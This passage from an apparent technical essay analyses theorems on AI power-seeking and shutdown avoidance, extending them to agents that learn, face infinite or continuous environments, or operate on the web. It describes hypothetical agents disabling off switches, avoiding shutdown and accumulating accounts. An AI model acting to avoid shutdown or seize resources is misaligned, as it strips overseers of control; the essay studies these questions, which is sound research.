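The trade-off between plasticity and empowerment is compatible with the claim that learning brings power, because it concerns how a particular agent behaves rather than what its position allows. In the guessing game, an agent that always follows the light, which is right 80% of the time, has 1 bit of plasticity. Its empowerment is zero because its guess adds nothing to what the light revealed. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the light has zero plasticity and 0.28 bits of empowerment. Yet the first agent wins 80% of the time and the second only half the time. For power-seeking, the relevant quantity is the maximum empowerment over all the ways an agent could behave, which the light raises from 0 to 0.28 bits.

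The trade-off also applies only within a single stretch of time. Abel and colleagues note that agents may alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment, so an agent can learn first and use what it learned later.

Their equality between an agent's plasticity and its environment's empowerment does point to a risk in relying on information. Whoever sets the light can determine which box an agent that follows it will open. If a rival takes control of the light and the agent still trusts it to be right 80% of the time, the agent wins only when the rival wants it to.

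## Agents that do not know how their environment works

Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that both the agent and anyone predicting its behavior know how the environment works. The agent chooses an optimal policy for the true dynamics, and Turner and colleagues picture an observer who deploys a system in "a known environment" and is unsure only of its reward function.

The theorems need little change if only the observer is ignorant of the environment. The agent still knows its situation and responds to it, so we only have to average over our own uncertainty. Suppose we are 90% sure that a robot has ten places to settle besides shutdown, and know nothing about its options otherwise. If it does have those ten places, avoiding shutdown is optimal under average reward for at least 10/11 of the reward functions in every orbit. The expected share is therefore at least 0.9 × 10/11, or about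 82%.

An agent's ignorance of how its environment works is harder to handle because it changes what the agent can do. Even an agent that observes its state perfectly may not know which states its actions will lead to.

### Power with a limited stock of policies

Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that POWER can overstate what a limited agent can achieve. In their example, there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They then adjust the measure and apply it to a small environment with 10^(10^10) actions.

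From the start state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, another leads to outcome 4, and the rest lead to outcome 5. The agent can try out actions in a simulator. It soon learns from random trials how to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find outcomes 3 and 4, because the number of actions has about ten billion digits. Even a trillion trials a second for a trillion years would give a total with only 32 digits.

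The adjusted measure replaces the optimal policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows about. With independent uniform rewards and no discounting, it gives these values:

| What the agent can do | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Reach all five outcomes | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

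Each value is the expected maximum of n uniform draws, where n is the number of outcomes the agent knows how to reach. The top row is an exception, because there the agent cannot choose and gets the average. An agent that can reach three outcomes keeps more power by going left, where it can choose between two, while a fully informed agent keeps more by going right, where it can choose among three.

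Their behaviour differs in the same way. The less-informed agent goes left for 2/3 of goals, and the fully informed agent goes left for 2/5. Learning the two rare actions would change the agent's first move for about 27% of goals, the difference between these two fractions.

The swap argument still works here if we apply it to the policies the agent knows. The right side contains a copy of the left for the fully informed agent, but the reverse is true for the less-informed agent, so most reward functions favour going left. The layout is the same in both cases, so an observer who has a perfect map but doesn't know what the agent has learned could predict the wrong direction.

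Turner and colleagues define this measure and give an example, but do not extend their main theorems to it. The measure also treats the agent's knowledge as fixed, although an agent can gain power by learning better policies as well as by moving to a better position. An agent that expects to learn may have reason to go where it currently knows how to do very little. In this environment, doing so without the simulator would be risky, because a wrong guess on the right leaves the agent in outcome 5 permanently.

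### Unknown dynamics as part of the hidden state

To weigh such gambles, an agent needs beliefs about what its actions do. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible set of dynamics, and updates it with Bayes' rule. Formally, the hidden state of a POMDP now includes the true dynamics, which never change, as well as the physical situation.

For example, suppose a robot's motor works either 90% or 50% of the time, and the robot considers both equally likely. If the motor works on the first three attempts, the robot becomes about 85% confident that the motor works 90% of the time.

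In practice, the motor's success rate could be any number between 0 and 1. Each rate makes a different hidden state, so there are infinitely many hidden states even if the robot can only be in one of two places. If every hidden state had its own reward, the orbits would be infinite and counting would no longer make sense. Some of these rewards would also represent strange goals, such as wanting to be in a certain room only if the motor is unreliable.

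Both problems disappear if rewards depend only on the physical state and there are finitely many of those. Let f_π(s, ν) be the expected number of discounted visits to physical state s when the agent follows plan π and the dynamics are ν, and let w(ν) be the prior probability of ν. Then

F_π(s) = Σ w(ν) × f_π(s, ν)

gives the visits the agent expects, where the sum runs over all possible dynamics and becomes an integral if they form a continuous range. The plan's expected value is again the sum of F_π(s) × R(s), so the swap argument holds whenever the expected visits on one side contain a copy of those on the other.

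The copies now depend on the prior as well as on the environment. Suppose the agent in the two-aisle warehouse knows which turn leads to which bay in the left aisle but not in the right one. This has the same effect as a dark sign in the right aisle. With uniform rewards, the agent goes left for about 71% of goals, although from the true layout one would expect a tie.

Priors can also affect how much an agent ever learns. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent that chooses between a familiar action and an unfamiliar one. The familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The unfamiliar action gives no reward until some unknown step i, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns prior probability 1/2 to the unfamiliar action never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible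 value of i.

With γ = 0.9, trying the unfamiliar action at step 0 is worthwhile. There is a 1/4 chance that it already gives reward, so one try is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% confident that the action never gives reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again, even if it would start giving reward at step 101.

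A different prior can lead the agent to explore again. Suppose it had originally given only a 1% probability to the action never paying and had scaled up the other probabilities to match. After the same failure at step 100, it would think there was a 44% chance that the action would be paying by step 1,000. Trying the action then would be worth at least 0.69, so the agent would try it. The two agents have the same goal, environment and experience, and differ only in their priors.

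AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment, has the same weakness. Cohen and colleagues note that it may stop exploring, depending on its prior and what it has observed. A prior can cover every possibility and still strongly favour some of them. Suppose an agent gives probability h to environments in which disabling its off switch leads to zero reward forever, and it has observed no evidence against them. If leaving the switch alone yields a reward of 0.3 per step, and disabling it would yield 0.9 in every other environment, the agent leaves the switch alone whenever h is above 2/3. It therefore never learns what disabling the switch would have done. Whether such an agent resists shutdown depends on its prior as much as on its goal or the structure of its environment.

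### Redirecting the training process

Turner and Tadepalli avoid the question of what the agent believes by treating training as a function that takes a reward function, or some other setting, and gives the probability of each kind of behaviour in the trained agent. In the simplest case, training is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if a single rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Their counting theorem then applies whether or not anyone involved knows the environment's dynamics or acts optimally.

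Some decision rules fail this test. A rule that always picks the same action ignores its settings, so rearranging them cannot change its choice. But many rules that are far from optimal pass. In Pac-Man, even agents that minimise average reward tend to stay alive under most reward functions, because staying alive keeps more outcomes available, and the larger set is more likely to contain the worst outcome as well as the best. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this tendency toward the larger set holds for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Their result does not assume optimality, but it still assumes knowledge of the dynamics, since the rule uses the true expected utilities.

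Turner and Tadepalli begin their treatment of learning with an agent that has 100 trials and five actions with fixed but unknown rewards. The agent usually takes the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε it picks one of the other four at random. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 0.6% for ε = 0.2. Moving the highest reward to another action therefore almost always redirects the trained agent to that action. When they compare any one action with the other four as a group, they obtain a ratio of four to one in favor of the group, the same as for an agent that knew the rewards from the start.

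Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test because the player must get past deadly traps to find most of the items. The result about leaving the first room assumes a perfect planner, which can reach any screen the game allows. Turner and Tadepalli prove this result but do not count the screens, so they only argue that the ratio in favour of leaving is very large.

For agents that have to learn the game Montezuma's Revenge, "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" offers an argument instead of a proof. Suppose the reward is the sum of fixed positive values for the items the player holds at the end, and training can explore the first room and the three rooms to its right. The player can then finish with nothing, a key, a sword or both. The argument is that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would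 send it out to get the sword. This describes a limited learner better than an ideal one, which would leave the room whatever the values because a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone.

A simplified version shows that the argument depends on how likely training is to find each item in the environment. Suppose the player can hold only one item, and training always finds the key but finds the sword with probability q. The trained agent takes the more valuable of the items that training found, so it stays if the key is worth more and leaves with probability q if the sword is worth more. Swapping the items' values therefore makes the agent more likely to leave than stay only if q is above 1/2. At q = 0.4, the agent is more likely to stay whichever item is worth more, even though both are available in the game.

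DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, is an extreme case. It never leaves the first room, so rewards in other rooms cannot affect what it learns, and rearranging the item values has no effect. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for thorough exploration, to be much easier to redirect. They speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently capable ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. If the first claim is true, the theorem supports the second. But whether a method is retargetable has to be checked for each environment, and a method that is easy to redirect among safe options may be hard to redirect towards options the agent can reach only by risking destruction.

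### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this risk by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is temporary and the agent can try everything without getting permanently stuck. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and consider agents that are guaranteed to learn to act optimally in any computable environment. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current situation. This standard is modest, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows.

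They prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. They count an agent as able to cause an event if recognisable opportunities keep recurring and, each time, some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

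The proof shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often. Suppose it tried some plan only four times. Its experience would then fit both the real environment and an imaginary one that behaves identically until the fifth try, then pays the maximum reward forever. If the agent never tries the plan again, it falls short of the best value in the imaginary environment forever, which breaks its guarantee. The same argument applies to any finite number of tries. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%.

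This argument assumes that the real environment never offers nearly maximal rewards indefinitely, since an agent that had them would have nothing better to look for. However, Cohen and colleagues find that the conclusion holds without this assumption for every agent then known to meet the standard. One of these agents, Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores more often when it expects to learn more.

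Because the theorem covers any event, it also applies to an agent's off switch. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to disable the switch and to press it, it will eventually do both, unless doing one first rules out the other. It does both to explore, whatever its goal, so disabling the switch is not power-seeking, although an observer could easily mistake it for an attempt to survive.

The theorem also reveals a conflict between assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other and assuming that shutdown is permanent. Under the first assumption, the agent can safely learn the dynamics, but Turner's thesis shows that all states then have equal POWER for a far-sighted agent, so no state is worth avoiding for the sake of power. The main shutdown theorem applies under the second, but the agent cannot learn by repeated trial and error what shuts it down. It has to know this in advance,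 infer it from safer experience or learn it from someone else.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that does the last of these. It explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human, choose its actions, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that, if Mentee does not look too far ahead, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero. But this guarantee is only relative to the mentor. If the mentor never uses an option that would give more control, Mentee may never learn that the option exists.

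### What a capable agent must know

We can also start from an agent that already succeeds at many tasks and ask what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue any goal from a large set, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. They measure a goal's depth by its number of steps, or subgoals. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent acts under different goals can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

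√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with an unknown probability, which is really 35%. The agent takes the action 20 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: reaching that state at most k times, or reaching it more than k times. With k = 6, an optimal agent commits to "more than 6", which has a probability of 58%. With k = 7, it commits to "at most 7", which has a probability of 60%. Dividing the k at which the agent switches by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the unknown probability, here 7/20, or 35%.

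For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.075 when the transition probability P is 50%. When P is 1%, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than P. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one that handles only limited depth, need not learn such rare transitions. An agent that cares only about the next step need not learn them either. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

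They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that randomise and see only part of the state, provided that the failure rate is below one half. It even covers an agent that always gets the same observation. Because there is no deadline, such an agent can move at random after its first move until it has visited the right state often enough. Only the first move, which commits it to one of the two goals, requires it to know the transition probability. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden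 states. If the goals concern observations instead, an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden world.

These results make the assumption of known dynamics more plausible for agents that are already good at a wide range of long tasks. They do not show that an agent will become that capable, or that it uses its knowledge to plan. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model of the world. An observer who doesn't know the dynamics could also use the method to work them out from the choices of an agent that does.

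But neither theorem covers permanent shutdown. Both assume finitely many states, fixed dynamics and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proofs rely on the agent taking the same action in the same state many times, which it can't do if the action might switch it off for good. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proves a related result for partially observed environments, in which the agent must encode a model of how its observations change. It assumes the environment resets between episodes, which again makes every mistake temporary. An agent could therefore meet the conditions of any of these theorems without knowing anything about what would permanently shut it down.

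## Infinite and continuous environments

A robot's position, speed and battery charge can each take infinitely many values. Turner and colleagues claim their results only for environments with finitely many states and actions, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise. In an infinite environment, swapping two sets of states still turns a goal that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger, but the other half of their proof, counting the goals that favour each set, no longer works.

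### Counting an infinite orbit

Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in one of infinitely many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possible assignment gives the rewards 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to shutdown and the rooms in a different order. Shutdown is best in the assignments that give it the reward of 1. With nine rooms and ten rewards, that would be a tenth of the assignments. With infinitely many rooms, infinitely many assignments favour shutdown and infinitely many favour a room. These two sets are the same size, because we can pair off their members with none left over.

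Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing the sizes of two sets. Their definition still applies here, but each set now counts as "most" because each has at least as many versions as the other. Each also has at least a hundred times as many, since multiplying an infinite number by a hundred leaves it unchanged. "At least half of every orbit" no longer has a clear meaning.

Equal probabilities do not solve the problem. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a reward function gives 1 to one state and 0 to all the others. Its orbit has one member for each state, and no probability distribution makes them all equally likely, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities add up to more than 1 and infinitely many zeros add up to 0. We could instead calculate the share of orbit members that reward an even-numbered state, counting only the first n states,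 and let n grow, but the result depends on the order of the states. In numerical order, the share approaches half. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, which also includes every state, it approaches a third.

The copy condition has a similar problem. Suppose the left wing of a building has a room for every even number, and the right wing has a room for every whole number from 1 upwards. Swapping left room 2 with right room 2, left room 4 with right room 4, and so on, places a copy of the left wing inside the right one and leaves the right wing's odd rooms unmatched. But we can also swap left room 2 with right room 1, left room 4 with right room 2, and in general left room 2n with right room n, which pairs every room in each wing with exactly one room in the other. Each wing therefore contains a copy of the other, so we cannot use the swap argument to rank one strictly above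 the other.

This happens only because the wings are separate. Suppose instead that one door leads to the even-numbered rooms of a single wing, and another leads to all of its rooms. No pairwise swap can then fit the larger set into the smaller one. Room 3 would have to swap with an even-numbered room, and that room would then move to an odd number.

### When no option is best

In an infinite environment, an agent may have no optimal policy. Suppose it walks down an endless corridor with a door at every step. Door n leads to an inescapable room with a reward of 1 − 1/n, and the corridor itself has a reward of 0. Under average reward, each room is better than the one before, but an agent that walks forever gets 0.

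Discounting solves the problem in this example. At γ = 0.9, the fourth room is best, worth about 0.492 per step, compared with about 0.486 for the third and 0.472 for the fifth, and later rooms are worth even less. But the main shutdown result is about agents that do not discount.

The swap argument still works if we replace each set's best value with its least upper bound, the lowest number that no option's value exceeds. The chain of inequalities holds for these bounds as long as rewards are bounded. The argument then shows which set lets the agent get more value, but it predicts the agent's behaviour only if the agent will accept slightly less than the bound.

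Turner notes that it is unclear how to define non-dominated options for an infinite set, and that a few key results fail there. One is the lemma that every reward function has a best option that is also non-dominated. The proof takes the options that tie for best and changes the rewards slightly until only one of them is best. This requires a gap in value between the tied options and the rest, so that a small enough change cannot make one of the rest best. Such a gap always exists with finitely many options, but may not with infinitely many.

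For example, if we draw lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle, the available ones might fill a shape like a running track, with two straight sides joined by semicircles. For one goal, all the lotteries along one straight side tie for best. None of them is uniquely best for any goal, since even the side's endpoints are best only for the goal that makes the whole side best. This goal therefore has many best options, but none is non-dominated. Lotteries on the curve come arbitrarily close to the best value, so using least upper bounds solves this problem too.

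### Inclusion without finiteness

Adding options to a set never lowers the least upper bound of their values under any goal, even when the set is infinite. So an agent that can get the same result by idling as by shutting down still does at least as well by staying on.

Tarsney's stronger result, that a random agent is more likely to choose a strictly larger set, assumes finitely many outcomes but allows infinite sets of lotteries, because the agent may randomise. The proof requires these sets to be convex (without dents), bounded and closed (including their edges). The result therefore covers an agent with a continuous dial that sets the probability of success anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. Closure matters because if the dial could reach every value below 0.7 but not 0.7 itself, adding 0.7 would enlarge the set without raising the least upper bound on expected utility for any goal.

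The result can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose one door leads to every room in an infinite wing, while another leads only to the even-numbered rooms. The first door gives access to strictly more rooms. But if each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 the rewards behind each door come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. The least upper bound is 1 for both doors, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

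Two other parts of Tarsney's argument need finitely many outcomes. The argument requires every region of utility functions with positive volume to have positive probability, but a space with infinitely many dimensions has no ordinary notion of volume. It also assumes that relabelling outcomes cannot turn a set of lotteries into a proper subset of itself, which can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. For example, if the outcomes are the integers, moving each one up by 1 turns the set {0, 1, 2, ...} into {1, 2, 3, ...}.

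An infinite set of options is easier to compare with shutdown than with another infinite set. If rewards are independent and uniform, and an agent can settle in any of infinitely many rooms, then with probability 1 at least one room is better than shutdown. As γ approaches 1, the agent's POWER approaches 1, compared with 1/2 if it is shut down.

### A probability measure in place of a count

The usual substitute for counting reward functions is a probability measure, which assigns probabilities to sets of them. Suppose the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, and swapping the smaller set with its copy leaves the measure unchanged. The swap turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set, and the resulting functions have the same total probability as the originals. The larger set is therefore at least as likely to be favoured.

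In a finite environment, independent and identically distributed rewards provide such a measure for every swap. A continuous interval has no useful equivalent. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Berti and colleagues, 2014) studies random functions on an interval that are measurable, meaning roughly that they are regular enough to have averages. If the values at different points are independent, the value at almost every point must be a fixed, nonrandom number.

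If the interval is divided into n cells with independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward across the cells has a standard deviation of about 0.29/√n, which is 0.09 for ten cells and 0.009 for a thousand. In the limit of infinitely many cells, every stretch of the interval has the same average reward under every goal.

Dropping independence but keeping full symmetry does not help. Alabert and colleagues also prove that if the values at any set of points have the same joint distribution as the values at any other set of the same size, and the variance is finite, then all points share one random value. Every such goal is therefore indifferent between all places.

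In a continuous environment, the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all its rearrangements, can also include functions that are not measurable. *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) shows that if a set of measurable functions on an interval includes every rearrangement of its members, each member is constant almost everywhere. Suppose a reward function is high on one part of the interval and low on another, and both parts have positive length. Some rearrangement moves the high rewards onto a set so irregular that its length is undefined. The average reward over the interval is then undefined too, so an agent cannot evaluate an option that spreads its time evenly over it.

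Both papers are about when all search algorithms do equally well on average. They apply here because they assume the same symmetry as an orbit, which includes every rearrangement. In a continuous environment, no measure over goals can stay the same under all rearrangements.

### Cutting the interval differently

A simple approach is to divide the space into cells and give each cell its own independent reward. Suppose an agent can enter either half of an interval and then settle anywhere in that half. The table uses uniform rewards and γ close to 1.

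| Cells in the left half | Cells in the right half | Probability that left is better | POWER after going left | POWER after going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.990 | 0.999 |

The two halves have the same length in every row, and only the cuts differ. Using finer cells does not remove the dependence on the cuts, because the probability stays at 10% as long as the right half has nine times as many cells as the left. By choosing the cuts, we can get any probability between 0 and 1. Duplicated states cause the same problem, but a continuous space has no original list of states to return to. The difference in POWER does shrink as the cells get finer, since the agent can then find a reward close to 1 in either half.

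Reasonable people could divide the same outcomes into cells differently. Suppose an agent can end up with any sum from $1,000 to $1 million. If the cells are equal in dollars, about half of them lie above $500,000. If each cell covers the same percentage increase, only 10% do. Whether most goals favour becoming rich then depends on which scale the modeller uses for money.

### Symmetries that could fix the measure

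Physical symmetry can justify some restrictions on the measure over reward functions. If no spot on a floor is special, the measure should stay the same when we shift the whole floor by a metre. Alabert and colleagues mention this weaker condition, called stationarity, which many smooth random functions satisfy. It rules out the uneven cuts in the table, because shifting the interval would move the small cells.

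Shifts are enough to compare POWER. A 30-metre hall contains a shifted copy of a 10-metre hall, so if the agent can settle anywhere, its average best reward is at least as high in the longer hall as in the shorter one.

But shifts are not enough to show that most goals favour the longer hall, because a shift, like a three-way cycle in a finite environment, is not a pairwise swap. Suppose the spots along a corridor have rewards that repeat in the order 0, 1/2, 1, and the pattern starts at a random point. Shifting the corridor does not change the probabilities, and each spot has the same average reward, yet each spot is worse than its right-hand neighbour in two cases out of three.

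A reflection swaps points in pairs. If the halls meet at a wall and reflecting the floor in that wall leaves the measure unchanged, the longer hall is at least as likely to be favoured as the shorter one. This power-seeking result applies to a continuous space without dividing it into cells and counting them.

These symmetries do not determine how quickly rewards vary from place to place. If rewards vary over about a metre, the best spot is roughly equally likely to be anywhere in the 40 metres, so the shorter hall is better for about 25% of goals. If rewards vary over kilometres, they rise or fall almost steadily across both halls, so the best spot is at one end or the other. The shorter hall is then better for about half of goals, although by very little. It is also unclear what should count as a shift for quantities such as money or battery charge.

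Counting can still work if we rearrange the rewards of whole regions instead of single points. Suppose a warehouse has ten identical aisles, each a continuous space. Any reward function assigns a pattern of rewards to each aisle, and we can reassign the ten patterns in at most 3,628,800 ways. A particular aisle is strictly the best in at most a tenth of these arrangements. This argument requires no probability measure, but it applies only where the environment divides into matching regions. We also can't use it to compare an aisle with a single shutdown state.

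### Visit distributions in continuous spaces

The swap argument also needs a continuous version of the visit distribution. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, work with such an object for continuous states and actions. They call it an occupancy measure, and it gives the share of discounted time that a policy spends in any region, including which actions it takes there:

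μ = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t μ_t

where μ_t is the probability distribution over states and actions at step t. A policy's value per step is the average reward under μ. This is the form that the swap argument needs, with an integral in place of a sum. The swap must then carry one policy's whole distribution onto another's, including how densely it is spread over each region, so stretching a short aisle over a long one does not produce a copy.

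The paper studies which optimal policy a training method converges to and proves nothing about power-seeking, but several of its warnings apply. In one example, an agent chooses any number between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of 1 only for exactly 1/2. The optimal value is 1, but an agent that spreads its choices over a range hits 1/2 with probability 0. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that this holds even for very flexible neural-network policies. They therefore judge policies against the best value that a reference policy can reach with positive probability, rather than the true optimum.

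This matters for shutdown, which an agent can usually choose exactly. Suppose a robot can shut down or settle somewhere in a 10-metre hall, and that shutdown and each millimetre of the hall have independent rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the robot can stop at any chosen millimetre, shutdown is best for about 0.01% of goals. If it can choose only among ten one-metre stretches, and comes to rest at random within the one it chooses, shutdown is best for about 49% of goals, because each stretch averages a thousand rewards and so is worth close to 0.5. The layout and goals are the same in both cases, but the less precise robot can make little use of differences in reward between individual millimetres.

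Jhaveri and colleagues also note that occupancy measures can converge without the policies converging, so a result about where agents end up would not necessarily show which action they take in a given state.

*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) describes the extreme points of sets of occupancy measures, meaning the measures that are not mixtures of others in the set. If a process eventually stops and no single state ever has positive probability, the extreme points are exactly the measures that deterministic policies produce, even when the policies must meet fixed limits on quantities such as average cost. Extreme points are a natural replacement for non-dominated options, but the two differ. On the running track, the points where the straight sides meet the curves are extreme, but no goal makes any of them uniquely best.

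### Very large finite environments

Turner has defended the restriction to finite sets by arguing that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes and plan only finitely many steps ahead. Having finitely many options guarantees that one is best, but the orbits are still infinite if goals can assign a separate value to each of infinitely many outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli state that their counting theorem does not assume a finite environment, but it does require a fixed, finite number of items to rearrange. It can therefore apply to a robot moving through continuous space if the robot's goals depend only on, say, which of ten parcels it delivers.

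The theorems hold just as well in very large finite environments, and some of the bounds get stronger. For example, standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent about 1.1 billion positions between 0 and 100 metres. If a robot can settle at each of them, the bound for multiple copies implies that, under average reward, shutdown is strictly best in at most about one in 1.1 billion versions of any reward function.

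A strong bound between two large regions may correspond to only a small difference in POWER. If the left wing has 1,000 rooms and the right wing has 2,000, the right wing is favored by at least two to one in every orbit, and the same bound holds for a million rooms against two million. With independent uniform rewards, however, the agent's POWER is about 0.9990 in the left wing and 0.9995 in the right, and the difference approaches zero as the numbers of rooms grow. This is consistent with the tie between the two infinite wings. The comparison with shutdown is more robust, because the difference in POWER approaches 1/2.

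Storing positions as digital numbers does not guarantee that the hall is divided evenly either. The 32-bit floating-point format represents small numbers much more finely than large ones, so about 95% of the positions it can represent in the 100-metre hall are in the first metre. If every representable position had an independent reward, the robot would settle in that metre for about 95% of goals.

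## Environments that change, grow, or contain the agent

Every environment so far, finite or infinite, has had a fixed set of states and fixed rules, and the agent has acted on it from outside. These assumptions don't hold for a language-model agent that runs errands for a company over the internet by reading web pages, writing text and operating other software. Websites change how they work, services appear that nobody had listed in advance, and the agent's own program and memory are stored on computers where other people can edit them. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement-learning systems should never stop learning, points out that fixed rules and the chance to return to earlier states are rare in deployment.

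### Rules with a limited memory

A website may lock an account after two failed logins in a row. The login page looks the same before and after the first failure, so the page alone does not determine whether another failure will lock the account. If a state is just a page, the environment is not Markov. It becomes Markov if the state also records whether the last login failed, which gives three states: a login page with no recent failure, a login page after one failure, and a locked account.

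Turner's *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* relies on this conversion without proving it, but the proof is short. Suppose the next observation depends on the last k observations, the k − 1 actions between them, and the agent's current action. Let a state be those observations and past actions. The next state drops the oldest entries and adds the newest, so its probabilities depend only on the current state and the current action. With 10 observations, 4 actions and k = 3, there are at most 10³ × 4² = 16,000 full-length states, so the state space is still finite.

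Unlimited memory, such as a site's permanent record of every visit, makes the number of states infinite unless a finite summary contains everything that matters. For example, a site that bans visitors after five complaints needs only a count from 0 to 5.

The conversion leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged but expands the set of goals the theorems cover. Suppose an agent can shut down or live in two rooms, where it can stay or cross at every step. With average reward and independent uniform rewards over states, shutdown is best with probability 1/3. If each state instead records the last two observations, shutdown still has one long-run state, but the rooms have four: staying in the first, staying in the second, and crossing in either direction. Shutdown is then best only if its reward exceeds the reward for staying in either room and the average reward of the two crossings, which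 has probability 13/48, or about 27%. If goals depend only on the current observation, the probability is again 1/3.

### Rules that depend on the date

If an office answers messages only on weekdays, adding the day of the week to each state makes the rules fixed again but multiplies the number of states by seven. Shutdown then becomes a loop of seven states. Corollary 6.14 no longer applies, because the agent cannot remain in any one state. Theorem 6.13 still applies, because swapping each day's shutdown state with the same day in one of the rooms turns the shutdown loop into a loop that the running agent can follow. The running agent can also pick the better room for each day. With an independent uniform reward for every combination of place and day, shutdown is best only about 12% of the time.

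A full date, unlike a weekday, never repeats. If each state includes the date, the agent visits every state at most once, so the environment has no loops or terminal states. The long-run share of time in any particular state is zero, so there are no recurrent state distributions for the average-reward theorems to compare. The orbits are also infinite, as in other infinite environments.

A probability distribution over goals still yields an answer, but an extreme one. Suppose each combination of place and date has an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After shutdown, the daily rewards average 1/2 in the long run, with probability 1. An agent that can choose between two rooms every day averages 2/3, so it is certain to prefer staying on. If it must pick one room and stay there forever, its rewards also average 1/2 and it is indifferent. Over an infinite horizon, then, the agent's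 preference depends on how much choice it has from day to day, not on the number of places where it could settle.

The shutdown result is stronger when the state includes a clock and the task ends after a fixed number of steps. The deadline keeps the environment finite, and rewards may differ from step to step. An agent that shuts down visits the shutdown state for step 1, then the one for step 2, and so on. In a deterministic environment, we can swap this path step by step with any path the running agent could follow. Both paths visit one state at each step, so their discounted weights match exactly. At every discount rate, therefore, at least as many versions of any reward function favour staying on as favour shutdown. Without the clock, the delay of passing through an entry state could make more versions favour shutdown. The argument requires goals that can value being off at step 5 differently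 from being off at step 6.

### Options that expire

A commenter on *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* suggested that uncertainty about its circumstances could make powerful positions useful to an agent with a single known goal, without any averaging over goals. Suppose the web agent expects one of ten equally likely changes to a site it depends on, and each change would make a different one of ten accounts the only useful one. With one account, it has a 10% chance of being able to continue, while having all ten guarantees that it can, whatever it is trying to do there.

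But change can also make old options worthless. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. In one example, the environment switches at random between several sets of rules and rewards, with probability 0.001 at each step. The agent sees its position but not which set is in force. No fixed policy for choosing actions from positions is optimal, because the best policy changes when the environment switches. In an experiment with ten sets, a learning algorithm that kept adjusting at a constant rate earned more reward than one that gradually stopped adjusting.

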